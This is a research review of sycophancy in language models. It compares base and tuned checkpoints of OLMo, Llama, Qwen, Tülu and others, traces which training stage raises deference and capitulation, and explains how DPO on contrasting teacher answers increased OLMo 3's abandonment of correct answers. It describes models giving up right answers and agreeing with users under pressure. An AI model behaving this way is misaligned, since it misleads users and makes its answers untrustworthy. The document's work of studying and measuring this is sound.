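Those tests asked for opinions, but Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with right answers. The questions came from four sets, one each on academic subjects, school science and common misconceptions, and one from Sharma and colleagues. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, and Tülu-3, which starts from the Llama-3.1 base model. The cases relevant to sycophancy are those where the model answered correctly on its own and an added line, such as "I think the answer is B", named a wrong answer.

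The *lead* measures how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one, and the *push* measures how much of that lead the claim removes:

$$\text{lead}=\log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})},\qquad \text{push}=\text{lead before}-\text{lead after}$$

A *flip* means that the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original lead. In this made-up example, the right answer is C and the user suggests B:

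| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C and of B, without the claim | 60% and 20% | 96% and 2% |
| Lead | 1.10 | 3.87 |
| Push | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Lead after the claim | −0.51 | 2.26 |
| Preferred answer after the claim | B | C |

The claim divides the odds of C against B by five in both models, but only the base model changes its answer, because C's lead there was small. A study that counted changed answers would rate the tuned model as less sycophantic, although the user influenced it just as much. The larger lead would also make the tuned model less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user was right.

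The real models differed in much the same way. Tuning made the median lead two to twenty times as large, depending on the lineage and question set, but changed accuracy by only a few points on three of the four sets. Tuned models flipped less often after a single prompt, even though the pushes were no smaller. To compare models fairly, Yao and colleagues sorted each model's questions into fifths by lead and compared results at equal leads.

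### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Every base model moved towards the option named in a claim, and how far it moved depended on the source. A professor moved the models more than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted moved them more than one who was only guessing. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in each lineage and question set. The tuned model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 cases. However, they chose the ten comparisons their argument relies on, and tuning did reorder some claims in the middle of the ranking.

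The base models deferred only modestly. Mentioning option B without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so much of that effect comes from having the letter in the prompt. Beyond that, a professor's or user's opinion added about one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 2.7. Tuning raised this to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama-3.1 family.

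Larger base models did not clearly defer more to users. A plain claim from the user moved Llama-3.1 by two to four units at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, and moved Qwen2.5's base models by 1.4 to 2.8 units at every size from 7 to 72 billion. As models grew, the professor's claim gained influence relative to the user's. Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues instead found a steep rise with size, perhaps because inferring a user's answer from a biography is harder than reading a letter the user names.

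### Capitulation in conversation

Yao and colleagues then let each model answer first and replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter at this point, leaving three base models to measure. These dropped at most 20% of their correct answers in every fifth except Qwen2.5's two with the smallest leads, and almost none in the fifth with the largest leads. Most tuned models dropped more than half of their correct answers when the leads were small, and Llama-3.1 Instruct dropped nearly all of them. Even in the fifth with the largest leads, tuned models dropped between 6% and 52%. At equal leads, every tuned model gave in more often than its base model, and this was already true after SFT.

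When the user replied "I think the answer is B", tuned models switched to the named option on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Putting the same sentence in the original prompt changed only 12–52% of their answers. On the fifth of questions with the largest leads, OLMo-2's tuned versions switched every time, while Qwen2.5 Instruct switched only about a quarter of the time.

Base models gave in to this reply too. Llama-3.1's base model switched on about half of its questions, whatever the lead. Base models also resisted the bare objection less on Sharma and colleagues' questions, which have only two options, so rejecting one answer effectively names the other. This suggests another reason why base models resist a bare objection, which is that they may partly be repeating their earlier answer. If a letter in the prompt raises its own probability, so does the letter of the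 model's earlier answer, and an objection that names no alternative gives the model no other letter to copy.

Other studies have found more capitulation in base models. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters dropped their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found both deference and capitulation before tuning in most of the 30 lineages it followed. Huang and Cai wrote the models' first answers themselves, so some of the answers the models abandoned were not ones the models would have given. Their main measure also uses a reply that states the opposite verdict, the kind that moved Llama-3.1's base model in Yao and colleagues' test. The studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Their prompt formats also differ, which can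 change the results.

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the dispute over base models arose because researchers were measuring two behaviours under one name. This helps explain later studies of conversations, but not the original disagreement, since nostalgebraist used Perez and colleagues' own questions. If a model had no preference between two answers, adding 1 to the log-odds of the user's answer would raise its probability from 50% to 73%. The 53.7% from davinci corresponds to adding about 0.15. So base models seem to differ in how much they defer, and a result from one family may not hold for another.

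### Deference as reasonable trust

Moving towards a claim is often sensible. If a professor who specializes in a topic says the answer is B, a careful listener should take B more seriously. How far to move depends on the speaker's reliability. For a speaker who is right with probability $a$ on four-option questions, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, the appropriate push is

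$$\log\frac{a}{(1-a)/3}$$

This gives 3.3 for a speaker who is right 90% of the time, 1.1 for one who is right half the time, and zero for one who guesses at random. The one unit that base models add for a user's opinion would be appropriate for a user who is right slightly less than half the time, so by this standard the models hardly defer too much.

The push on a reasonable listener should also be the same in log-odds however confident the listener is, so the listener would flip only when the lead was small. Yao and colleagues found roughly this for single prompts. Within a model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between fifths, while the lead grew several-fold.

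The models' responses to the unreliable stranger are harder to reconcile with sensible trust. Someone who is right only 5% of the time should push a listener away from the suggested answer, by 1.8 units on the formula above, but no claim pushed any model away from the option it named. Base models of every size tested treated the unreliable stranger's claim about the same as a bare mention. Tuned models did discount it, by around four units in the larger Qwen2.5 Instruct models, so tuning made deference more sensible in this case.

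Tuning may also have made some models trust users too much. A push of two to four units is appropriate only if the user is right between 71% and 95% of the time, and the prompt gives no evidence of that.

Trust in testimony cannot explain the conversational results. The sentence "I think the answer is B" carries the same information before and after the model has answered, yet tuned models followed it far more often afterwards. For its firmest answers, OLMo-2 almost never followed the user's suggestion when it came before the model's answer, but always did when it came after. The evidence for a pretraining prior is therefore stronger for deference, some of which is justified, than for capitulation, which is harder to defend.

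### Assistant text in pretraining data

A recent base model may also have learned from other assistants to yield to users. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people have since posted many of its conversations online. If tuning made early assistants sycophantic, a later model could learn sycophancy from their transcripts during pretraining. Researchers would then find it in the base model and attribute it to ordinary human text, even though it originally came from the tuning of earlier assistants.

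Before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic and Google had already trained the models studied by Perez and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, so transcripts of ChatGPT cannot explain those models' deference. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral released the three base models in Yao and colleagues' conversation test after ChatGPT had become popular, but these models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Whatever assistant text they had seen was not enough to make them give in as tuned models do.

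Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, measured how much assistant text some of these collections contain by counting the phrase "as an AI language model". The phrase never occurs in the Pile, a collection from before chatbots were common. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection similar to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and between 2,398 and 2,931 times per billion in the Tülu 3 SFT data. The 1-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 often wrote about chatbots, but seldom in the voice of one. When Šekrst asked it direct questions about its inner life, it described itself as an AI in only 0.8% of its continuations.

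This counts against the idea that a recent base model is already effectively an assistant. But few assistant replies contain the phrase, so it misses most assistant text. A base model can also yield without writing as an AI, because it only has to predict that the assistant in a transcript will back down when a user objects.

Some developers also deliberately add instruction data to pretraining, beyond the transcripts already in web text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a late stage of pretraining, often called mid-training, on a smaller and more specialized mix of text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), 16.6% of the smallest version of that mix was FLAN, instruction data of the kind that made PaLM agree with users more. So OLMo 2's base model, the starting point for one of the five lineages, had already been trained on material that developers normally save for SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025)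 lists both FLAN (5.0%) and the Tülu 3 SFT data (1.1%) in its 100-billion-token mid-training mix.

Huang and Cai tested OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model before and after this data entered its training. They gave it a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy, and supplied a first verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model abandoned the supplied verdict 24 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user made a neutral remark. After 2,000 steps of mid-training, the difference was 59 points. At that stage, bare challenges such as "Are you sure?" did not make the model abandon the verdict more often than the neutral remark did (−3 points), but after another 2,000 steps the difference was 17 points.

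Deference without an earlier answer barely changed when the concentrated instruction data was added. Both before and after, switching the user's stated opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong" raised the model's probability of answering "wrong" by about 67 points. In this model, deference came from earlier text, while much of the capitulation appeared when that data was added. This fits the split that Yao and colleagues drew, although part of what they attribute to tuning can begin in a base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found internal directions for character traits, including sycophancy, after only 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining.

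Instruction data may not be the only cause of the jump. The same mix added mathematics and worked reasoning, and Huang and Cai say they cannot isolate the ingredient responsible. The model also became better at following a conversation. At the end of ordinary pretraining, it abandoned the supplied verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark, almost as if it had ignored its first answer, but this fell to 22% by step 4,000. A model cannot respond properly to "I don't think your answer is right" until it keeps track of that answer, so any data that taught it to do so might have made it possible for the model to give in.

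The pretraining data for Apertus 8B also included instruction-style text, but an opposing opinion never added more than 26 points during pretraining, and the effect showed no sustained upward trend. It was 10 points at the end of pretraining, and SFT raised it to 27. Instruction-style text is therefore not enough by itself to cause a sustained rise, and its content or timing may matter.

The helpful character that a base model can imitate may come from text about people rather than chatbots. *The Assistant Axis*, a January 2026 paper, took the internal direction that marks the assistant character in tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and strengthened it in the base versions. The base models then tended to write as helpful human characters, and the direction's association with being an AI seems to come mostly from later training. People in helping roles often defer to those they serve,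 so ordinary text about them could teach models some of the same habits, though the experiment did not test whether the models yield to users.

The two sources will become harder to separate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Researchers could measure the effect of assistant text directly by pretraining two models on the same data, with assistant text removed from one copy, and giving both the same tests of deference and capitulation.

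## Sycophancy measured at each training stage of open models

Base models already defer to users, but tuned assistants give up their own answers far more readily, so some stage after pretraining must increase the deference. Many researchers assume it is preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by running the same tests on the released checkpoints of three models with open training recipes: Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

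### Scores at each stage

The scores below are percentages from three benchmarks, and higher means more sycophantic. SycEval takes arithmetic and medical questions that the model first answers correctly, then has a user insist on a wrong answer. The user may simply assert it, claim to be an expert, give a false justification or cite an invented paper. Each version appears once after the model's answer and once before the question, so the score combines cases where the model abandons its answer with cases where it defers to a claim the user made first. The opinion benchmark reuses questions from Perez and colleagues, on which a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as emotional validation and vague advice.

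| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
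| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's. The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points.

The 92% figure slightly overstates the role of SFT, because a neutral model would reach more than half of Tülu 3's final score on the opinion questions. On those questions, Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points during SFT and 7.2 during DPO. Gains are also harder near the top of the scale, and the two gains are almost equal in log-odds (0.77 and 0.72). On the philosophy questions alone, SFT added 1.3 points and DPO added 13.2.

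OLMo 3 is the largest exception. Its opinion score rose by 13.9 points between SFT and release, more than SFT had added. DPO added only 2.2 of those points. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, added the other 11.7, whereas the same kind of stage added only 1.5 points to Tülu 3. Neither preference labels nor SFT therefore explains OLMo 3's rise well.

### Opposite changes inside one average

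SFT lowered the SycEval score of all three models, but only because they changed their arithmetic answers less often when challenged. Tülu 3's sycophancy rate fell from 55% to 28% on arithmetic but rose from 61% to 80% on medical questions. SmolLM3's rates moved in the same directions, and OLMo 3's medical rate barely changed. One possible reason is that SFT made the models more confident in their arithmetic.

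The measured effect of SFT also depends on which earlier checkpoint it is compared with. SmolLM3 went through mid-training on reasoning data between its base and SFT checkpoints, which cut its SycEval score to 24.5%. SFT then more than doubled yielding, though it remained below the base model's level. On opinions, the mid-trained model scored 96.1%, higher than any later SmolLM3 checkpoint.

DPO had mixed effects on OLMo 3's social sycophancy. On the Reddit posts in ELEPHANT where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, DPO raised emotional validation from 74% to 88% and indirect advice from 66% to 84%, but lowered acceptance of the poster's framing from 88% to 71%. The ELEPHANT scores in the table average four of the benchmark's seven measures for open-ended replies, leaving out indirect advice and framing on these posts. With all seven, Tülu 3's score would rise by 1.5 points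 during DPO instead of falling by 0.8, and the preference stage would raise sycophancy in five of nine comparisons.

The base scores are the least reliable. Only 15–48% of the base models' ELEPHANT replies were coherent and relevant, and the table counts only those. SycEval also has no neutral follow-up, so it can't separate answers that changed because of pressure from answers an inconsistent model would have changed anyway.

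### Scoring the training data

To find out which data might teach sycophancy, Yang and colleagues looked for an internal direction that accompanies it. They took 450 of the opinion questions and ran each through the model twice, once ending with the letter that agreed with the user and once with the other letter. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first and averaging gives

$$v=\frac{1}{450}\sum_{i}\big[a(p_i,c_i^{+})-a(p_i,c_i^{-})\big]$$

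where $p_i$ is the question, $c_i^{+}$ the agreeing letter, $c_i^{-}$ the other letter, and $a$ the activations at that letter in one chosen layer. The agreeing letter was A in exactly half of the questions, so that the direction would not simply mean "A".

They then ran samples of the training data through the finished model. Each example's score is

$$s(x)=(\bar a(x)-\mu)\cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

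where $\bar a(x)$ averages the activations over the example's answer (or the whole text, for pretraining documents), and $\mu$ is the average over all the sampled data. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than average.

SFT and preference data had the same average score for SmolLM3 (0.025). Preference data scored higher for OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052), and SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001). But the models were trained on far more SFT examples than preference examples, about 43 times as many for SmolLM3, 17 times for OLMo 3 and 7 times for Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

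Yang and colleagues call these scores suggestive rather than causal. A passage can activate a direction without training the model to follow it. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of maths problems about invented people, typically ones like working out what Mr. Johnson spends on tickets and snacks when he takes his three children to the pool. The model has nobody to flatter in these problems, so the direction may partly track named characters or a cheerful tone, which the biographies in the opinion questions also contain.

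Adding the direction while the model ran made open-ended replies more sycophantic. A judge's average score on a 100-point scale rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3. On the multiple-choice questions, adding the direction at high strength made the models lean towards "Agree" even where agreeing with the user meant choosing "Disagree".

Counting examples is a weak way to compare SFT and DPO data, because SFT teaches a model to imitate one answer, whereas DPO teaches it to prefer one answer over another. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones, so the preference data favoured whatever the direction measures. A small set of such contrasts could affect a model more than a large set of answers that all score about the same. The method also can't explain OLMo 3's late rise, because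 developers release only the prompts and rewards from that stage, with no answers to score.

### How often a model yields, and on which questions

An average also doesn't show which questions a model gives in on. Two models might get the same score because each abandons half of its answers under pressure, one on questions about honesty and the other on questions about money. A developer who had tested only the first model would be unprepared for the second.

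Huang and Cai measured how much the models yielded, and how this varied across questions, at 741 checkpoints from their 30 lineages. At each checkpoint, they ran their test with supplied verdicts on 240 moral stories, again counting only changes beyond those that followed a neutral remark.

Sycophancy rose at different stages in different lineages. In OLMo 3, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 during mid-training, whereas K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first released checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. The median change from base to final model was 0.11 across lineages, with increases in some and decreases in others. The Think version of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model capitulated more than its base, while the Instruct version, built on the same base, capitulated less.

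The pattern across stories developed later. To measure it, Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly the released model would react to an opposing opinion on each story. They first used only an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, because some verdicts are unstable whatever the user says. They then added that checkpoint's own reactions to the opinion:

$$I = 1-\frac{\text{squared error with both}}{\text{squared error without the reactions}}$$

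If the error falls from 100 to 15, $I$ is 0.85, meaning that the earlier checkpoint's reactions removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. The sibling in this table is another assistant built on the same base model.

| Released model | Base | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 3% | 44% | 85% | 19% |
| Tülu 3 70B | −1% | 69% | 98% | 44% |
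| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 15% | 46% | 92% | 11% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 9% | 92% | 93% | 14% |

The DPO figures are high partly because only the final reinforcement learning separates the DPO checkpoint from the released model, so the two should behave similarly. The low base figures are more informative. OLMo 3's base model yielded a great deal, but its reactions were a poor guide to where the models trained from it would yield. The figures for sibling models also count against a pattern inherited from the base, since two models trained from the same base should then yield on the same stories.

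Two assistants built on Llama 3.1 8B received the story about peanuts in a friend's cookies, a case chosen for its extreme contrast. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant.

Much of the inherited pattern seems to disappear during SFT. Five versions of OLMo 3 went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. For these, the base model removed 33–94% of the error on a similar measure covering all the user's replies, and 5–76% when prompts were in a chat format.

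For checking a model before release, its own earlier checkpoints may be a better guide than sibling models. Huang and Cai used both to predict which 20% of the stories would make Tülu 3 70B react most to pressure. The model's own DPO checkpoint identified 90% of those stories, compared with 50% for a sibling and 20% expected by chance.

### Why some tests find capitulation in base models

The studies disagree about base models largely because they put different kinds of pressure on different kinds of answer.

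| Study | First answer | User's reply | Result in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | The model's own correct choice | An objection with no alternative | Little capitulation |
| Huang and Cai | A verdict the researchers wrote | The opposite verdict, compared with a neutral remark | Capitulation in most lineages |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's own correct answer | A named wrong answer, often with invented support | 59–78% of correct answers lost, including when the claim came first |

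Models give up a planted answer more easily than one they chose. Huang and Cai planted each of the two verdicts in turn on every story, so abandoning a verdict the model leaned against counted as capitulation even if it corrected a mistake. Comparing against a neutral remark removes the changes that would have happened without pressure, but the planted verdict may still start with a smaller lead than a chosen one. In OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter models, the user's opinion influenced the second verdict more than the planted verdict or the model's own judgment did. In the two released 32-billion-parameter models, the model's own judgment had the most influence.

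The wording of the user's objection also matters. A bare objection, with no alternative answer, gives a base model nothing to copy. SycEval's objections include invented evidence, which gives the model an apparent reason to change its answer. A model that accepts a convincing fake citation may be mistaking it for real evidence rather than trying to please the user.

### Swapping the tuning data

These two studies compared checkpoints that developers had already trained. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned models themselves so that they could swap the data. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds per combination, for a total of 12 models.

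One study measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Models with the same base were more alike in their biases than models tuned on the same instruction data, the opposite of what we would expect if the biases came from that data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tight and well separated, was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model and 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by others showed the same tendency.

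Pretraining explained more than the instruction data did, but even grouping the models by pretraining gave only loose clusters. The two base models also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues also trained only small added matrices and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, and both choices may have preserved more of the base model's behaviour than full tuning would.

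Sycophancy was not among the 32 biases. The closest was the bandwagon effect (adopting a view because others hold it), and its results don't clearly support either origin. Three OLMo models that differed only in their random seed scored 0.02, 0.27 and −0.02 on it, a wider spread than the gaps between the averages for the four combinations of base model and data.

The overall result does not necessarily contradict the weak link that Huang and Cai found between a base model and its descendants, because the two studies asked different questions. Models built on OLMo may resemble one another more than they resemble models built on T5, yet still differ in which stories make them yield. Itzhak and colleagues also stopped after instruction tuning, so they did not test the effect of preference training.

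### From a stage to a cause

A model with a high sycophancy score at the SFT checkpoint reached that level before its own preference stage, so that stage's labels were not needed to produce it. This is good evidence against the common account that preference tuning introduces sycophancy into a model that lacked it.

It is much weaker evidence against annotator bias in general, because the older models that wrote much of the SFT data had been through preference tuning and could have passed on habits that human raters rewarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. As a first check, they scored a Stanford collection of human preference data and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data. This is little evidence of what the older models learned from their own raters.

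An unchanged average is also weak evidence that a stage had no effect. Tülu 3's ELEPHANT score moved by less than a point during DPO, but on the moral stories, its checkpoint after DPO predicted the released model's reactions far better than the checkpoint before (85% against 44%). The tests differ, so the two results can't simply be combined, but a stage can change which cases a model gives in on without much changing how often it gives in. Such a change need not come from labels that favour agreement, because any training that alters how a model interprets moral stories could have the same effect.

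To find the cause, researchers need to train models from the same SFT checkpoint and vary only the preference data or the loss. Blank and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 3 and found that DPO had a larger effect than these benchmark averages suggest.

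## How OLMo 3 became more sycophantic from neutral preference data

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model abandoned far more correct answers after DPO than before, although its preference data contained almost no examples of an assistant backing down. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the change to the two models that wrote half the answers in the data.

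The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, and then objected to its answer. The 11 objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and none named another option. A model's score is the share of its answers that changed from right to wrong, averaged over the objections. All 49 models in the study were tested on the same 1,000 questions, drawn from the 1,032 out of about 14,000 that every model had answered correctly. This makes the scores comparable but leaves mostly easy questions.

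The rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage. After DPO, one objection never changed the model's answer and another changed it 92% of the time, so the model was not simply losing track of its answer whenever a conversation continued.

### Preferred answers from a large model, rejected ones from a small model

OLMo 3's preference data consists of about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size, so no person or judge model compared the two. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are longer conversations.

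The recipe with a fixed winner is called delta learning. Its premise is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could have written a better answer than either. According to slides for the RLHF Book, an earlier version tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, paired with worse ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

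Blank and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint on each half separately. The GPT-judged half raised capitulation to 21.1%, and the delta-learning half raised it to 38.1% (the paper's text gives 35%). Of the two Qwen models, Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its answers on the same test and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6%. The OLMo model trained on the delta-learning half capitulated nearly three times as often as Qwen3-32B, its more sycophantic teacher, so it had not just copied that teacher's rate.

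### Swapping the teachers

Blank and colleagues tested whether the difference between the teachers mattered by having nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the delta-learning prompts again. They then trained 15 new students from the same starting checkpoint with the same settings, each on answers from a different pair of teachers in one family. The best predictor they report for the students' capitulation rates is the log-ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the capitulation rates of the teachers that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. It explained 76% of the variation.

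Another run used the original two teachers but reversed the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answer was always preferred. Capitulation fell to 0.6%, compared with 12.5% for the SFT model. The answers came from the same two models in both runs, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference. Reversing the labels also lowered accuracy on the full MMLU test from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model often reached the length limit before giving a letter. The model still responded to users' objections, giving up 82% of its answers when an objection named a wrong option.

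Blank and colleagues also tested Tülu 3. DPO on its original data, in which a GPT model had judged answers from a varied pool, lowered capitulation from 11.4% to 7.0%. When they kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO raised capitulation to 27.0%, so the prompts did not cause the rise.

### Why the ratio should matter

Suppose someone had to guess which of two answers came from the chosen teacher. The best strategy would be to ask how much more likely each answer is under that teacher than under the other. DPO learns to make the same guess, so with unlimited data its implicit score approaches

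$$\hat r(x,y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two teachers give to answer $y$. That score is also $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and setting the two equal gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The student starts from its own behaviour and exaggerates whatever distinguishes the chosen teacher from the rejected one, rather than converging on the chosen teacher. If the chosen teacher yields 10% of the time, the rejected teacher 2%, and the student 10% before training, then training with $\beta=1$ multiplies the reference model's probability of yielding by five and slightly lowers its probability of holding firm. After rescaling so that the two sum to 100%, the student yields 38% of the time, far more often than either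 teacher.

However, the derivation only describes answers to the prompts in the data, which contain hardly any objections from users. Something the student learns from ordinary questions must also affect how it responds when a user objects, and the derivation doesn't explain what that is. OLMo 3's version of DPO also divides the score by the answer's length, so the formula would not hold exactly even for the training prompts.

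If the contrast between answers drives the effect, other methods that use a contrast should produce it too. Six of them, including KTO and SimPO, gave capitulation rates between 32% and 45%. The highest rate, from APO-Down, is unreliable because about half of that model's second replies contained no usable answer. SFT on the preferred answers alone gave a rate of 21.3%, an increase a little under half as large as DPO's. So the contrast adds a good deal, but imitating the preferred answers also made the model more sycophantic.

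### Searching for the guilty examples

Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with more than one turn. A keyword search followed by a language-model check found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, typically by asking the model to add something it had missed. In all 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the preferred one was better.

The model could still have learned to favor agreement in general. Shapira and colleagues showed that sycophancy can grow if agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. To check for this, Blank and colleagues had a language model rate how much each answer endorsed the user's view. On average, preferred answers agreed with the user very slightly less than rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a belief, it was the preferred answer in 87.3% of cases if the belief was true and 10.6% if it was false. A model trained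 on such labels should learn to agree when the user is right, yet capitulation more than doubled.

This is good evidence that annotator bias in these labels did not make OLMo 3 more sycophantic. However, Qwen3-32B may have learned sycophancy from human raters, as may the older models used to generate much SFT data.

A small set of subtly sycophantic examples might have caused the increase even if the data contained no obvious ones. To look for such a set, Blank and colleagues measured how the model's activations on the test changed between SFT and DPO, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched that change. Removing the 60,000 best matches had only a weak effect. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples chosen by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

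A second search ranked pairs by how much the instruction "You yield to social pressure" raised the relative likelihood of the preferred answer. Under OLMo 3's own training settings, the 25,000 highest-ranked pairs produced no more capitulation than 25,000 random ones. The number of pairs mattered much more. Random samples from the delta-learning half produced capitulation rates of 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, nearly the rate of the released DPO model. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the data, so filtering out the worst examples would leave much of it in place.

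Ai2, which built OLMo 3, has published the model's preference data and intermediate checkpoints, so others could repeat the search. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a language-model judge flagged fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and that more of these were among the rejected answers than the preferred ones. When they used their own detector to filter out 30,000 pairs, sycophancy fell slightly.

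### What could carry the signal

The nearest precedent is subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes picked up the preference for cats. According to the paper's title, the effect comes from low-rank adapters, but Blank and colleagues updated all the weights when they used OLMo 3's training settings, so adapters can't explain that result. Full written answers can also contain more ordinary clues than number sequences can. Answers from two Qwen models of such different sizes presumably differ in tone, structure and how closely they follow the request, and some of these differences may correlate with yielding to the user.

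The most obvious difference is capability. In the Qwen and Llama families, the largest model in the study was also the most sycophantic, so a student trained to prefer the stronger model's answers was usually also trained to prefer the more sycophantic model's answers. Across the 16 teacher pairs that Blank and colleagues list (the original and the 15 new ones), the gap in the teachers' MMLU accuracy explains about 80% of the variation in the students' rates, slightly more than the log-ratio does. Both figures depend heavily on the six pairs that include Qwen3-0.6B, which almost never yields to a bare objection. Among the other ten pairs, the accuracy gap explains about 41% and the log-ratio about 18%, but ten students are too few for either number to be precise.

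Pairs are more useful when the more accurate teacher is also the less sycophantic one. The table gives percentages, with the preferred teacher's figure first. All the students started from 12.5%.

| Preferred and rejected teacher | Teachers' capitulation | Teachers' MMLU accuracy | Student's capitulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | 5.3 and 6.7 | 76.2 and 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-14B | 6.7 and 5.3 | 67.2 and 76.2 | 6.6 |
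| OLMo-2-7B over OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 and 27.1 | 55.9 and 71.6 | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 and 46.4 | 71.6 and 55.9 | 11.9 |

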